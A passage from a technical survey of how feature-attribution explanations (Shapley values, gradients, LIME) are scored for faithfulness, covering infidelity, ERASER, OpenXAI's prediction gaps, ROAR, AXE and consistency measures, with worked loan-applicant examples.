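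The opposing view is that the classifier does use age, and that an explanation should report this. If we change only the age on the young patient's record, the input becomes (0, 1) and the diagnosis changes to healthy. This input is on-manifold, since it matches the healthy old patients in the table.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) made the general case for this view before Wilming and colleagues derived their results. It argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. Marginal values are favored for explaining why a bank refused a loan, because the attributions should be true to the model. Finding genes that affect a drug response needs attributions that are true to the data, which favors conditional values.

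Chen and colleagues tested the first claim on LendingClub loans by setting each applicant's top-ranked features to their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting a feature to its average. Their gene experiment is more informative. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. Conditional Shapley values still don't meet Haufe's standard, since they give age a value of 0.5.

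The two sides disagree more about what the explanation is for than about the facts. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, write that suppressors can influence a model's predictions. Haufe and colleagues also accept that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones. They object when people draw further conclusions from a feature's use. For example, a hiring model with a nonzero weight on sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly points out that attributions alone can't distinguish noise removal from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a misleading correlation.

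That warning about interpretation is sound, but the association property is not a good definition of a correct vector. Suppose two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, so the property requires both to have zero importance, even though together they determine the target. Martin and Haufe use an example of this kind to argue that importance must take combinations of features into account. Their causal version of Shapley values does this and still gives suppressors like age zero importance, but it requires knowing how the data arose.

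A benchmark therefore has to specify which question e* answers. For the young patient, (0, 1) is correct if the question is how the classifier's score differs from an average patient's, and (1, 0) is correct if the question is which measurement carries information about the disease. At n = 1, an explainer that has a feature agreement of 1 with one of these answers has a feature agreement of 0 with the other.

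## Scoring by changing the inputs

Nobody has the correct vector for a complex model's decision about a real applicant, but anyone who can query the model can test a proposed vector. The tester uses the explanation to choose some features, changes them, and compares the model's new score with the old one. In the loan example, a vector that ranks debt first implies that changing the applicant's debt to the average should lower the refusal score a lot, and doing so lowers it from 3 to −1.

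Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, sort eight such scores into three groups. The first group tests whether the importances predict how much the output changes. The second tests whether disturbing the top-ranked features changes the output, and the third tests whether the output stays the same when only the other features are disturbed or removed. Shanklin et al. prove that three scores, one from each group, can each rank a different importance vector first for the same prediction.

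### Predicting the size of the change

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the importances as slopes and check the changes they predict. If δ is the amount subtracted from the input, then

infidelity = E[(Σ δᵢeᵢ − (s(x) − s(x − δ)))²]

The sum is the predicted drop in the model score, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The tester chooses the distribution of δ.

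Setting the loan applicant's debt to its average means δ = (2, 0, 0). The gradient, (2, 2.5, −1), predicts a drop of 2 × 2 = 4, which is exactly right. The Shapley values, (3, 1.5, 1), are contributions, so we divide them by the applicant's differences from the average, (2, 1, −1), to get slopes of (1.5, 1.5, −1). These slopes predict a drop of 3 for debt instead of 4, a drop of 1.5 for missed payments instead of 2.5, and the correct drop of 1 for income. Their mean squared error across the three features is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.667.

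| Change to the applicant | Infidelity of the gradient | Infidelity of the Shapley values, as slopes |
|---|---|---|
| One feature set to its average | 0 | 0.667 |
| Two features set to their averages | 1.333 | 0.667 |
| All three set to their averages | 4 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise on all three, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.0516 |

The gradient counts the 2 points from D·M twice whenever debt and missed payments change together, so its squared error in the third row is 4. The Shapley values split those 2 points between the two features, so they are wrong when only one of the two changes.

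Yeh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Occlusion (as slopes) has the lowest infidelity when the tester replaces one feature at a time, the gradient when the changes are tiny, and Shapley values when the tester replaces random sets of features, weighted as in KernelSHAP. If the only change is to replace all the features at once, any complete vector has an infidelity of 0. That includes the contributions (0, 0, 5.5), which attribute the whole refusal to income, so the zero in the third row is weak evidence for the Shapley values.

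They also advise comparing slopes and contributions separately. If we forgot to divide the Shapley values by the differences, their infidelity for single-feature replacements would be 3 instead of 0.667, and most of that would come from a mistake in units.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of a squared error. For sets S of a fixed size,

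faithfulness correlation = corr(Σ eᵢ over S, s(x) − s(x with S at the reference))

This score takes contributions as input. Higher is better, and the maximum is 1. The table compares three vectors with the drops from replacing one feature (4, 2.5 and 1) and two features (4.5, 5 and 3.5).

| Vector | Sets of one feature | Sets of two features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference, (4, 2.5, 1) | 1.00 | 0.65 |
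| Shapley values, (3, 1.5, 1) | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Raw gradient, (2, 2.5, −1) | 0.79 | 0.06 |

The winner again depends on the size of the sets. With many features, there are too many sets to try them all, so Bhatt and colleagues sample some at random and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

Unlike infidelity, correlation has the defect of staying the same when a constant is added to every importance. Subtracting 2.5 from each entry of (4, 2.5, 1) gives (1.5, 0, −1.5), which also scores 1.00 on single features. But under the new importances, missed payments play no role in the refusal and the low income counts in the applicant's favor.

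### Removing the top features, or keeping only those

Many scores use the vector only to rank the features. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, define two of them for the probability p of the predicted class:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without the top n)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(only the top n)

Higher comprehensiveness is better, because removing the features that mattered should make the model less confident. Lower sufficiency is better, because those features alone should nearly reproduce the prediction. (The name is unfortunate, since a high sufficiency means that the features were insufficient.)

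For the loan applicant with n = 1, the selected feature is debt using Shapley values and missed payments using the gradient. Here, "without" a feature means with that feature set to its average.

| Top feature | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Debt (Shapley values) | 0.684 | 0.575 |
| Missed payments (gradient) | 0.330 | 0.833 |
| Random choice, on average | 0.362 | 0.726 |

The gradient does worse than a random choice on both scores, although each of its slopes is correct. One more missed payment would raise the classifier's score more than one more unit of debt. But the applicant is two units from the average in debt and one in missed payments, so removing debt has the larger effect. At n = 2, both vectors select debt and missed payments, so their scores are equal.

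DeYoung and colleagues also report results for random rankings, which is useful because the raw numbers are hard to interpret. On movie reviews, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 and sufficiency of 0.093 over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. They say how to measure faithfulness is an open question and don't claim that their metrics are the best.

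Deletion and insertion curves extend the idea to every n. A deletion curve starts from the full input and plots the probability as features are removed in order of importance. An insertion curve starts from the reference and plots the probability as features are added in the same order. The area under the curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion, and it is also a way to combine the results for different n. With the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1, the loan applicant's areas are as follows.

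| Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, missed payments, income (Shapley values) | 0.322 | 0.591 |
| Missed payments, debt, income (gradient) | 0.440 | 0.505 |
| Debt, income, missed payments | 0.301 | 0.505 |

The last ranking has the best deletion area, although neither explainer produces it. Once debt is set to its average, missed payments add only 0.5 to the log-odds and income adds 1, so removing income second lowers the probability faster. For insertion, missed payments should come second, because they add 2.5 once the applicant's debt has been inserted. Even for a model this small, an explainer can therefore do well on one curve by doing worse on the other.

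### Small random changes

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for tabular data, add a small amount of Gaussian noise instead of replacing values. If x′ is the noisy input, both of their scores have the form

prediction gap = E[|p(x) − p(x′)|]

The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds the noise to the top n features, and a higher value is better. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds it to all the other features, and a lower value is better.

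The gradient now scores better than the Shapley values for the loan applicant, reversing the earlier result. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and n = 1, the PGI is about 0.009 for the gradient, whose top feature is missed payments, and 0.007 for the Shapley values, whose top feature is debt. The PGU is about 0.008 for the gradient and 0.010 for the Shapley values. The result reverses because adding noise of equal size to each feature tests the slopes, so the applicant's distance from the average no longer matters.

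The same reversal appears in published results on HELOC, a dataset of home equity credit records. For a logistic regression, Agarwal and colleagues found an average PGI of 0.076 for the gradient, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random importances. These scores make SHAP look barely better than guessing. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) also explains a linear model on HELOC, but replaces features with their averages in order of importance. There, a SHAP variant was among the best explainers and the gradient did about as well as random importances.

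Neither study shows that SHAP or the gradient describes a linear model badly. Iselborn and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, certain contribution methods are optimal when the test replaces values with the reference. A test that adds equal noise to every feature would likewise reward ranking the features by their coefficients. Integrated Gradients seems to have been computed as a contribution method in one study but not in OpenXAI, where its ranking matched the coefficients perfectly. That match suggests that OpenXAI left out the multiplication by the difference from the reference.

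### Changes that never cross the threshold

If the output is a hard label, small noise may not change it. Rawal and colleagues explain the prediction at (2, 2) of a two-feature model that returns 1 whenever the first feature is above 0. The first feature is the one that matters, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 takes it below 0 only about 3 times in 100,000, so the PGI is practically 0 whichever feature the explanation ranks first. At a standard deviation of 2, the PGI for the first feature rises to 0.16, but many of the altered inputs then lie away from the data.

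The loan applicant has the same problem. For the label to change, missed payments would have to fall by 1.2 or debt by 1.5. Noise of 0.1 essentially never causes a change that large. With noise of 1, the hard-label PGI is 0.115 for missed payments and 0.067 for debt.

Rawal and colleagues argue that one can't tune the noise without already knowing what explanation to expect. That objection is strong for hard labels, but OpenXAI measures probabilities, which respond to small noise in a logistic regression or a neural network. Decision trees are a harder case because their probabilities, like hard labels, change in steps.

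Replacing a whole feature makes a plateau less likely but doesn't rule one out. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that measure only whether the predicted label changes. For the loan applicant, the comprehensiveness version separates debt from missed payments, because only replacing debt with its average reverses the refusal. The sufficiency version gives both features the lowest score, because neither is enough for a refusal by itself.

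### Altered inputs unlike real data

Removing a feature may change the output a lot because the altered input is strange, rather than because the feature is important. The impossible samples that Burger counted for surrogates are one version of this problem, which people can also exploit.

*ERASER*'s scores are easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) wraps a text classifier in a program that changes the output when it detects missing words. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based importances from 0.13 to 0.61, while the classifier's accuracy measure stayed at 58.2. Random importances rose from 0.05 to 0.65, far above the 0.16 that the best explainer reached without the wrapper.

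Rawal and colleagues tried a similar attack on tabular models. Each model uses a protected feature, such as sex or race, on realistic inputs, but a harmless feature when the input looks artificial. An explanation that names the protected feature should therefore score better than one that names the harmless feature. PGI failed this test for three of ten models and PGU for seven. For one model trained on German Credit, the PGI was 0.032 for the correct explanation and 0.148 for the false one.

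PGI's result was accurate for noisy inputs, where that model does respond to the harmless feature. But an auditor wants to know how the model treats real applicants, who are not noisy copies of one another. The danger is smaller, but still present, for a model that wasn't built to deceive.

One reply is to use realistic replacement values. Because debt and missed payments have a correlation of 0.5 in the earlier example, people with as many missed payments as the applicant have an average debt of 0.5, not 0. Replacing the applicant's debt with 0.5 lowers the log-odds by 3 instead of 4. The applicant's missed payments are average for somebody with this much debt, so replacing them with that average doesn't change the log-odds.

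The three single-feature drops are now (3, 0, 1) instead of (4, 2.5, 1). The inputs are more plausible, but the drop for missed payments is now 0, even though the classifier certainly uses that feature. This is the conditional version of feature removal, with the same advantages and drawbacks as in Shapley values. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues object to such refinements because most importances have a meaning only relative to a reference, and a test that replaces features with something else is biased against them.

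### Retraining after removal

The other reply is to train a new model on the altered inputs. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the top-ranked features from every input in the dataset, retrains on what is left, and measures the new model's accuracy. An explanation scores better if accuracy falls further. Many popular explainers did no better than a random ranking of features on this test.

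Cai and colleagues attribute much of this result to the signs of the importances. ROAR removes the features with the highest signed importances, so features with large negative importances stay in the data, and these can be very informative about the correct answer.

Suppose, for example, that a lending model decides on income alone and that a positive importance means a push towards refusal. Income then has a positive importance for poor applicants and a negative one for rich applicants. Removing the top feature sets income to its average for the poor. It leaves income unchanged for the rich, because some unused feature with an importance of 0 ranks higher for them. A new model trained on the changed data can learn that exactly average income means refusal. Its accuracy hardly falls, so a perfectly correct explainer fails the test.

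The obvious fix is to rank features by absolute value. Cai and colleagues also reverse the procedure, keeping the top-ranked features and removing the others, so that higher accuracy is better. In image experiments that removed 90 percent of each input, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random under ROAR. When Cai and colleagues reversed the procedure, Integrated Gradients did best on all three datasets, as they had expected from its theory.

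That agreement is less reassuring than it seems because, as they note, their test removes features by inserting the same reference that Integrated Gradients uses to represent absent features. The other two explainers have no reference. Still, on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did well on the test for one type of network but was nearly indistinguishable from random for another.

Full retraining also takes a lot of compute. Cai and colleagues retrain only the model's last layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, which is about 100 times faster. Another advantage is that most of the original model stays unchanged.

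Retraining also introduces new errors, because the new model can learn from the removal itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, removed the center of every image in a dataset, which contained the object to be recognized. In a second version, they also blanked out a small region at the edge whose position depended on the class. Both versions destroyed the same useful information, but the retrained model's accuracy was 0.66 on the first and 0.88 on the second. ROAR would therefore rate an explainer that led to the second removal as much worse.

 

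Duplicate features cause another problem. The earlier model uses debt and ignores a copy of it, so a correct explanation ranks debt first. When ROAR deletes debt, the new model uses the copy instead, and accuracy stays the same. The result then reflects what the dataset contains rather than what the original classifier does. ROAR also gives one number for a whole dataset, so it can't score the quality of a single applicant's explanation.

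### Signs and sizes

Because PGI and PGU use absolute changes, reversing every sign in a vector leaves both scores the same. A loan applicant shown the vector (−4, −2.5, −1) would read that debt, missed payments and income all counted against refusal, but it would get the same PGI and PGU as (4, 2.5, 1). Reversing the signs also leaves comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the two curves the same if the tester ranks features by absolute value.

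Iselborn and colleagues designed Directed Prediction Change to check the signs given by explainers that return slopes. The test replaces features with their averages, once from most to least important and once from least to most. Each change in the output counts for the explanation if it goes in the direction the slope predicts, and against it otherwise.

For the loan applicant, the replacements lower debt and missed payments and raise income. The gradient, (2, 2.5, −1), correctly predicts that each replacement lowers the refusal score. If we read the Shapley values, (3, 1.5, 1), as slopes, the positive value for income wrongly predicts that raising income increases the score. Accordingly, on the linear HELOC model, the gradient rose from near the bottom under plain replacement to the top under directed replacement, and the SHAP variant often did worse than random. Iselborn and colleagues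 sensibly recommend plain replacement for scoring contributions and directed replacement for scoring slopes.

The directed test also avoids random sampling, so repeated runs give identical results. Infidelity with Gaussian noise averages over random draws, and on skin images its estimates varied so much that explainers were hard to tell apart without hundreds of draws. Iselborn and colleagues used 640 model evaluations per image for infidelity and 40 for their directed test. The median running time was 5,714 seconds for infidelity and 577 seconds for the directed test.

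Iselborn and colleagues say that the two tests measure the same property, but their evidence is mixed. Low infidelity is good, so a negative correlation means that the tests agree. Across explainers other than LIME, the rank correlation was −0.71 for the linear HELOC model and −0.42 for a neural network. But among LIME's many settings on the same neural network, it was +0.70, so settings that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the infidelity values, which is plausible but doesn't establish that the directed test was right.

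The directed test also checks the direction of a change without adjusting for how far the input moved. For the loan applicant, the gradient ranks missed payments above debt, but replacing debt causes the larger drop because the applicant's debt is further from average. Even a correct gradient can therefore score worse because of how it ranks the features.

Scores that use only the ranking are also unaffected by the sizes of the importances. The vectors (4, 2.5, 1) and (100, 2.5, 1) get the same comprehensiveness, sufficiency, curve areas and prediction gaps. Li and colleagues propose two measures that take the values into account. Soundness is the degree to which the features with high importances are predictive, and completeness is how fully the vector reveals the predictive features. (This "completeness" is different from the rule that importances add up to the change in score.) Infidelity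 already uses the values, and for single-feature replacements it would penalize the 100 heavily, so Li and colleagues overgeneralize when they describe existing faithfulness tests as based only on rankings.

### Scores that an explainer can win by construction

Yeh and colleagues present their results as a way to unify explainers, but Rawal and colleagues see in the same kind of result a reason for distrust. Their argument concerns any score that checks a vector's predictions on artificial inputs. Let N(x) be the artificial inputs around x, and let F measure the error of a prediction. The loss over the dataset X is

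L = (1/|X|) Σ_x Σ_z F(s(z), s(x) + e(x)·(z − x))

where x runs over X and z over N(x). The second argument of F is a straight-line prediction that starts at the explained input and uses the importances as slopes.

The vector e(x) appears only in the terms for its own input x. We can therefore minimize the loss one input at a time, by choosing

e′(x) = argmin_e Σ_z F(s(z), s(x) + e·(z − x))

Every inner sum is then as small as possible, so no other explainer can score better than e′. With squared error, e′ is a simple form of LIME for Gaussian noise, approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks, and is KernelSHAP for suitably weighted mixtures. The choice of artificial inputs and error measure therefore determines which explainer scores best.

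The derivation fits infidelity exactly, but it doesn't fully apply to PGI, which uses only the ranking of features and never compares a predicted change with an actual one. Rawal and colleagues nevertheless extend it to PGI, which they describe as interchangeable with LIME except that it uses absolute instead of squared error. A weaker version of the argument does hold, since an explainer that ranked features by how much noise moves the probability would have the highest possible PGI at n = 1.

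Circularity is a serious problem when using these scores to choose between explainers. If LIME scores better than SHAP on infidelity with Gaussian noise, the result mostly reflects the choice of Gaussian noise. Circularity is much less of a problem when checking whether an explainer has accurately computed what it was designed to compute. If two runs of KernelSHAP disagree, infidelity measured on fresh mixtures with the Shapley weights would show which run came closer to the best possible fit. In this case, it helps that the score and the explainer have the same target.

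## Scoring by recovering the model's output from real data

Rawal and colleagues propose AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), a score that needs neither a known correct vector nor artificial inputs. If a vector ranks the right features first, people who resemble the applicant on those features should mostly get the same decision from the model. This idea follows user studies in which good explanations helped people predict a model's output.

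### How AXE scores a vector

To score an explanation e of an input x:

1. Take the top-n features of e, by absolute value.
2. Ignore all other features in the dataset X.
3. Find the k inputs in X that are closest to x on the features that remain.
4. Predict the label of x from the model's labels for those k neighbors.
5. Compare this prediction with the model's actual output, m(x).

The labels are the model's outputs, not the true outcomes. Each explanation gets its own nearest-neighbor search, because a single model shared by all explanations would measure the dataset instead of the explanations.

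Suppose that the lender has six past applicants on file, and we want to score explanations for the refused applicant, (2, 1, −1).

| Past applicant | D | M | I | Log-odds s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0 | 3.48 | Refused |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.46 | Refused |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.10 | Approved |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.9 | −0.42 | Approved |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −2.45 | Approved |
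| 6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.90 | Approved |

The Shapley values, (3, 1.5, 1), rank debt first. With n = 1 and k = 3, the neighbors are the three people with debt closest to 2, applicants 1, 2 and 3. The model refused two of them, so the share that matches is 2/3. The gradient, (2, 2.5, −1), ranks missed payments first. Its neighbors are applicants 2, 4 and 5, and only one matches. At n = 2, both vectors select debt and missed payments, so they get the same score.

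The number of neighbors matters in a dataset this small. With k = 1, the only neighbor on debt is applicant 3. The model approved applicant 3 because of an average payment record and a good income, so the Shapley vector would score 0.

Rawal and colleagues used n = 4 and k = 5 for the diabetes patient whose four explanations conflicted. The gradient scored 0.4, LIME 0.6, Integrated Gradients 0.8 and SHAP 1.0. They conclude that SHAP is the most useful of the four for predicting the model's behavior.

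These scores are all multiples of one fifth, so they appear to be the share of the five neighbors with the patient's label. The published algorithm instead checks whether the predicted label is correct. If a majority vote of the five neighbors decided that label, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP would all score 1 and the gradient would score 0. Even when scored by share, SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one neighbor. An explanation whose neighbors each had a 50 percent chance of matching the patient's label would score 0.8 or more 19 percent of the time, so SHAP's lead for this one patient is weak evidence.

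The published algorithm also searches the whole dataset for neighbors and doesn't exclude x. If x counts as its own neighbor, every explanation scores 1 at k = 1, unless other patients have exactly the same values on the chosen features. At k = 5, every explanation gets at least 0.2 from x alone, and the gradient's 0.4 would mean that only one of the four other patients matched. Rawal and colleagues' k = 1 results differ between explainers, which suggests that they either excluded x or had many such ties. Anyone who computes AXE should exclude x.

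### Why only real inputs count

The principle of on-manifold evaluation is that an explanation's quality score should not change if the model's outputs change only on off-manifold inputs. AXE satisfies this principle because it uses the model's outputs only for inputs in X. Sarpong and Commey describe another way to avoid unrealistic inputs, which is to generate the replacement values with a second model. AXE doesn't need such a model, which would itself have to be checked.

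Rawal and colleagues illustrate the principle with the two-feature model from the discussion of PGI. The model returns 1 whenever the first feature is above 0. The data are 20,000 points in four equal clusters, centered at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). Rawal and colleagues explain the model's prediction at (2, 2).

If an explanation ranks the first feature highest, the neighbors are points whose first feature is close to 2. They come from the two clusters on the right, where the model returns 1 for nearly every point, so the score is about 1. If an explanation ranks the second feature highest, the neighbors come from the two upper clusters. The model returns 1 in only one of these, so the score is about 0.5. AXE scored the correct explanation higher for neighborhoods of up to about 10,000 points.

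AXE gives the wrong explanation a lower score here because of the clusters at (−2, 2) and (2, −2). Without them, the two features would always be high or low together, and the wrong explanation would also score 1.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) formalizes the principle by requiring explainers to give identical importances to any two models that agree on all inputs the data distribution can produce. In its example, x₂ = δx₁ for all real data. One model returns βx₂ and another returns βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). The added term is 0 for all real data, so the models' outputs are identical there, but the slope for x₁ is 0 in the first model and −γδ in the second. All eight explainers the paper tested, including KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, gave x₁ a nonzero importance in the second model.

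The paper counts these as errors because it also requires zero importance for any feature that is independent of the output given the other inputs. Here, knowing x₁ tells us x₂, so x₂ must get zero importance too. This leaves both inputs with zero importance, even though the forecast plainly depends on them.

### Altered classifiers and random explanations

The main experiment uses the altered classifiers on which PGI failed three of ten tests and PGU failed seven. These classifiers use a protected feature to decide outcomes for real people, but LIME or SHAP attributes the outcomes to a harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand, each with a single important feature, and compared their average scores.

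AXE ranked the true explanation above the false one in all ten tests. The true explanations scored between 0.955 and 1.000, and the false ones between 0.680 and 0.765. The true explanation also scored above the average for all remaining features every time, which was not required to pass. PGI would have done worse under that stricter rule, because in two of its seven passes, both on COMPAS, the remaining features scored more than ten times as high as the protected one.

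This is good evidence that misbehavior on artificial inputs does not distort AXE's results. But the test favors AXE. For real people, these classifiers' predictions depend almost entirely on the protected feature, so people with the same value of that feature nearly always get the same prediction. A harder test would include a harmless feature that is strongly correlated with the protected one.

Rawal and colleagues also compared seven explainers on four datasets, for linear models and neural networks. One explainer returned random importances, and a good score should clearly separate it from the rest. They found that none of the earlier scores did so reliably, and that PGI and PGU ranked the random explainer particularly well. AXE gave broadly similar results for 1, 3, 5 and 9 neighbors. But Rawal and colleagues don't say whether AXE clearly separated the random explainer in every case,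 and they rescaled each measure's scores, which hides the absolute differences.

In their 2026 follow-up, Rawal and colleagues apply AXE to Rashomon sets, which are sets of models with similar predictions. Explanations of two such models should differ if the models decide differently, and should be the same if the models differ only on off-manifold inputs. The paper relies on the same ten tests, so it is not independent confirmation.

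AXE does not always meet the first of these demands. If two models return the same label for everybody in the dataset, any given vector gets the same AXE score for both, even if one model uses debt and the other uses a copy of it. The follow-up's conclusion that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes is therefore too strong.

### What AXE cannot distinguish

A small example shows the problem. The model returns 1 when X₁ is positive and never reads X₂.

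| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (used) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| X₂ (unused) | −2.9 | −2.1 | −1.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With n = 1 and one neighbor other than the point itself, an explanation that names X₁ and one that names X₂ both score 1.0, because each point's nearest neighbor on either feature has the same label as the point. Changing X₂ alone would break the tie, but only by using inputs such as (3, −2.9), which are unlike any in the data. No score that uses only these six predictions can break the tie, because a model that classified by the sign of X₂ would make the same predictions.

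An unused feature can score better than a used one. Suppose a model refuses applicants when D + M is above 0, where debt (D) and missed payments (M) are independent and normally distributed. The dataset also includes a credit bureau's risk score equal to D + M, which the model doesn't use. At n = 1, a vector whose top feature is the risk score would score close to 1 in a large dataset. A vector whose top feature is debt would recover only about 75 percent of the decisions by majority vote, even though the model uses debt.

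Like the other ranking-based scores, AXE ignores the signs and sizes of the importances. SHAP's score of 1.0 for the diabetes patient is therefore no evidence that it gave body mass index the right sign.

Class sizes also affect the scores. If a lender approves 95 percent of applicants, about 95 percent of neighbors chosen on an irrelevant feature will be approvals. An uninformative explanation therefore scores about 0.95 for an approval and about 0.05 for a refusal. The average over all applicants is 0.905. Uninformative explanations score near 0.5, as Rawal and colleagues expect, only if the classes are about equal in size.

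This probably explains the false explanations' scores of 0.68 and 0.69 on German Credit. The altered models there favor men, who make up about 69 percent of the dataset, so always guessing the larger class would be right about 69 percent of the time. It is fairer to judge an AXE score against the scores of randomly chosen features for the same applicant.

When n is above 1, the distances depend on the features' units, so measuring debt in dollars instead of thousands of dollars can change which points count as neighbors. When n equals the total number of features, every vector selects all of them and gets the same score.

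### True to the model or true to the data

Whether the tie between X₁ and X₂ is a fault depends on what an explanation should describe. Chen and colleagues distinguish attributions that are true to the model from those that are true to the data. In one example, they used the health records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index.

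As with the ignored copy of debt, marginal Shapley values gave body mass index zero importance and conditional ones gave it some. In the conditional version, the importances of the features in the model became relatively smaller, so adding a column to the analysis can change the explanation even when the model stays the same.

Chen and colleagues see a possible use for this. If a lender removes race from its model but keeps features that reveal it, conditional values for race could expose the model's indirect dependence on race. They add that a simple check of correlations would also find it. They recommend being true to the model for most explanations.

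Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, take the opposite view and define an attribution as valid only if the explainer builds it from the unmodified dataset. LIME and the usual forms of SHAP do not meet this definition because they query artificial inputs. Shapley values computed by retraining the classifier on every subset of features do, but they take too much computation. Li and Ting accept that LIME and SHAP serve a different aim, understanding the model over the whole input space. They argue that this aim has few practical applications, because people mostly want to know how a model behaves on the kind of data it was trained and approved for.

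Their own explainer, DFAX, compares how common the input's value of a feature is in two groups:

eᵢ = density of xᵢ among inputs with the same predicted label − density of xᵢ among the others

DFAX queries the model only on points in the dataset. For point 6 of the small example, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, it gives X₁ an importance of 0.581 and X₂, which the model doesn't use, a slightly higher importance of 0.585.

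*ExplainerPFN* (2026) acknowledges this limitation. It estimates importances from the data and the predictions without access to the model, and notes that such importances can be true only to the data, not to the model. The same reasoning applies to AXE, which describes the model's decisions instead of real outcomes but can't tell which of several correlated features produced them.

Conditional methods, which aim to be true to the data, inherit the errors of whatever estimates the conditional distribution. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also objects on causal grounds that if feature X₁ causes X₂, conditioning on X₂ changes the distribution of X₁, even though X₂ does not influence X₁. Marginal values have a causal problem too, because they leave out the indirect effect of X₁ through X₂.

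Human preferences aren't enough to decide which method is better. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant of Shapley values that analysts rated clearest draws each absent feature independently, which makes impossible inputs even more common than in the ordinary marginal version.

Li and Ting's argument is convincing for the altered classifiers, because their behavior on artificial inputs doesn't matter to any real applicant. It is weaker when a refused applicant asks which entries on the form the lender's model used. If the model uses debt but not its copy, correcting an error in the copy won't change the decision, and an explanation that includes the copy would mislead the applicant. Answering the applicant requires going beyond past inputs, either by changing one entry or by inspecting the model.

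The gene experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests a way to reduce the conflict. Conditional values helped there because the model was a lasso, which picks only a few genes from each correlated group. When Chen and colleagues instead trained an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, the marginal values also spread the credit. A researcher who wants credit for correlated features can therefore choose a model that uses them and still explain it accurately.

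### Whether equal explanations come with equal predictions

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, also test explanations by comparing predictions for real inputs. Unlike AXE, one of their two measures uses the explanations of the other inputs as well. Suppose an image classifier labels a photo "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". All photos with that explanation should get the same label, which they call consistency. All photos that contain a zebra should get the same label too, even if some have another explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". They call this sufficiency. (It differs from the *ERASER* score of the same name.) For an input x and another input x′ drawn at random from a stated distribution:

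consistency(x) = Pr[m(x′) = m(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)]

sufficiency(x) = Pr[m(x′) = m(x), given that e(x) applies to x′]

The global versions average these over all x.

Measuring sufficiency requires a rule for when an explanation applies to another input. Importance vectors have no obvious rule, so Dasgupta and colleagues analyze only consistency for LIME, SHAP and gradients. AXE in effect supplies one by treating an explanation as applicable to the k people closest to x on the explanation's top-n features.

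To estimate consistency from a dataset X, let a(x) be the number of inputs, including x, that have the same explanation as x. Let b(x) be the number of those that also have the same prediction. The estimate is

(1/|X|) Σ [b(x) − 1] / [a(x) − 1]

where terms with a(x) = 1 count as 0. Subtracting 1 excludes x itself, which AXE's published algorithm does not do. For example, if five applicants get the same vector and the model refuses four of them, each refused applicant scores 3/4 and the approved one scores 0, for an average of 0.6. For sufficiency, a(x) instead counts the inputs to which the explanation of x applies.

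Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

4/|X| + [Σ p(π)·exp(−(|X| − 1)·q(π))]²

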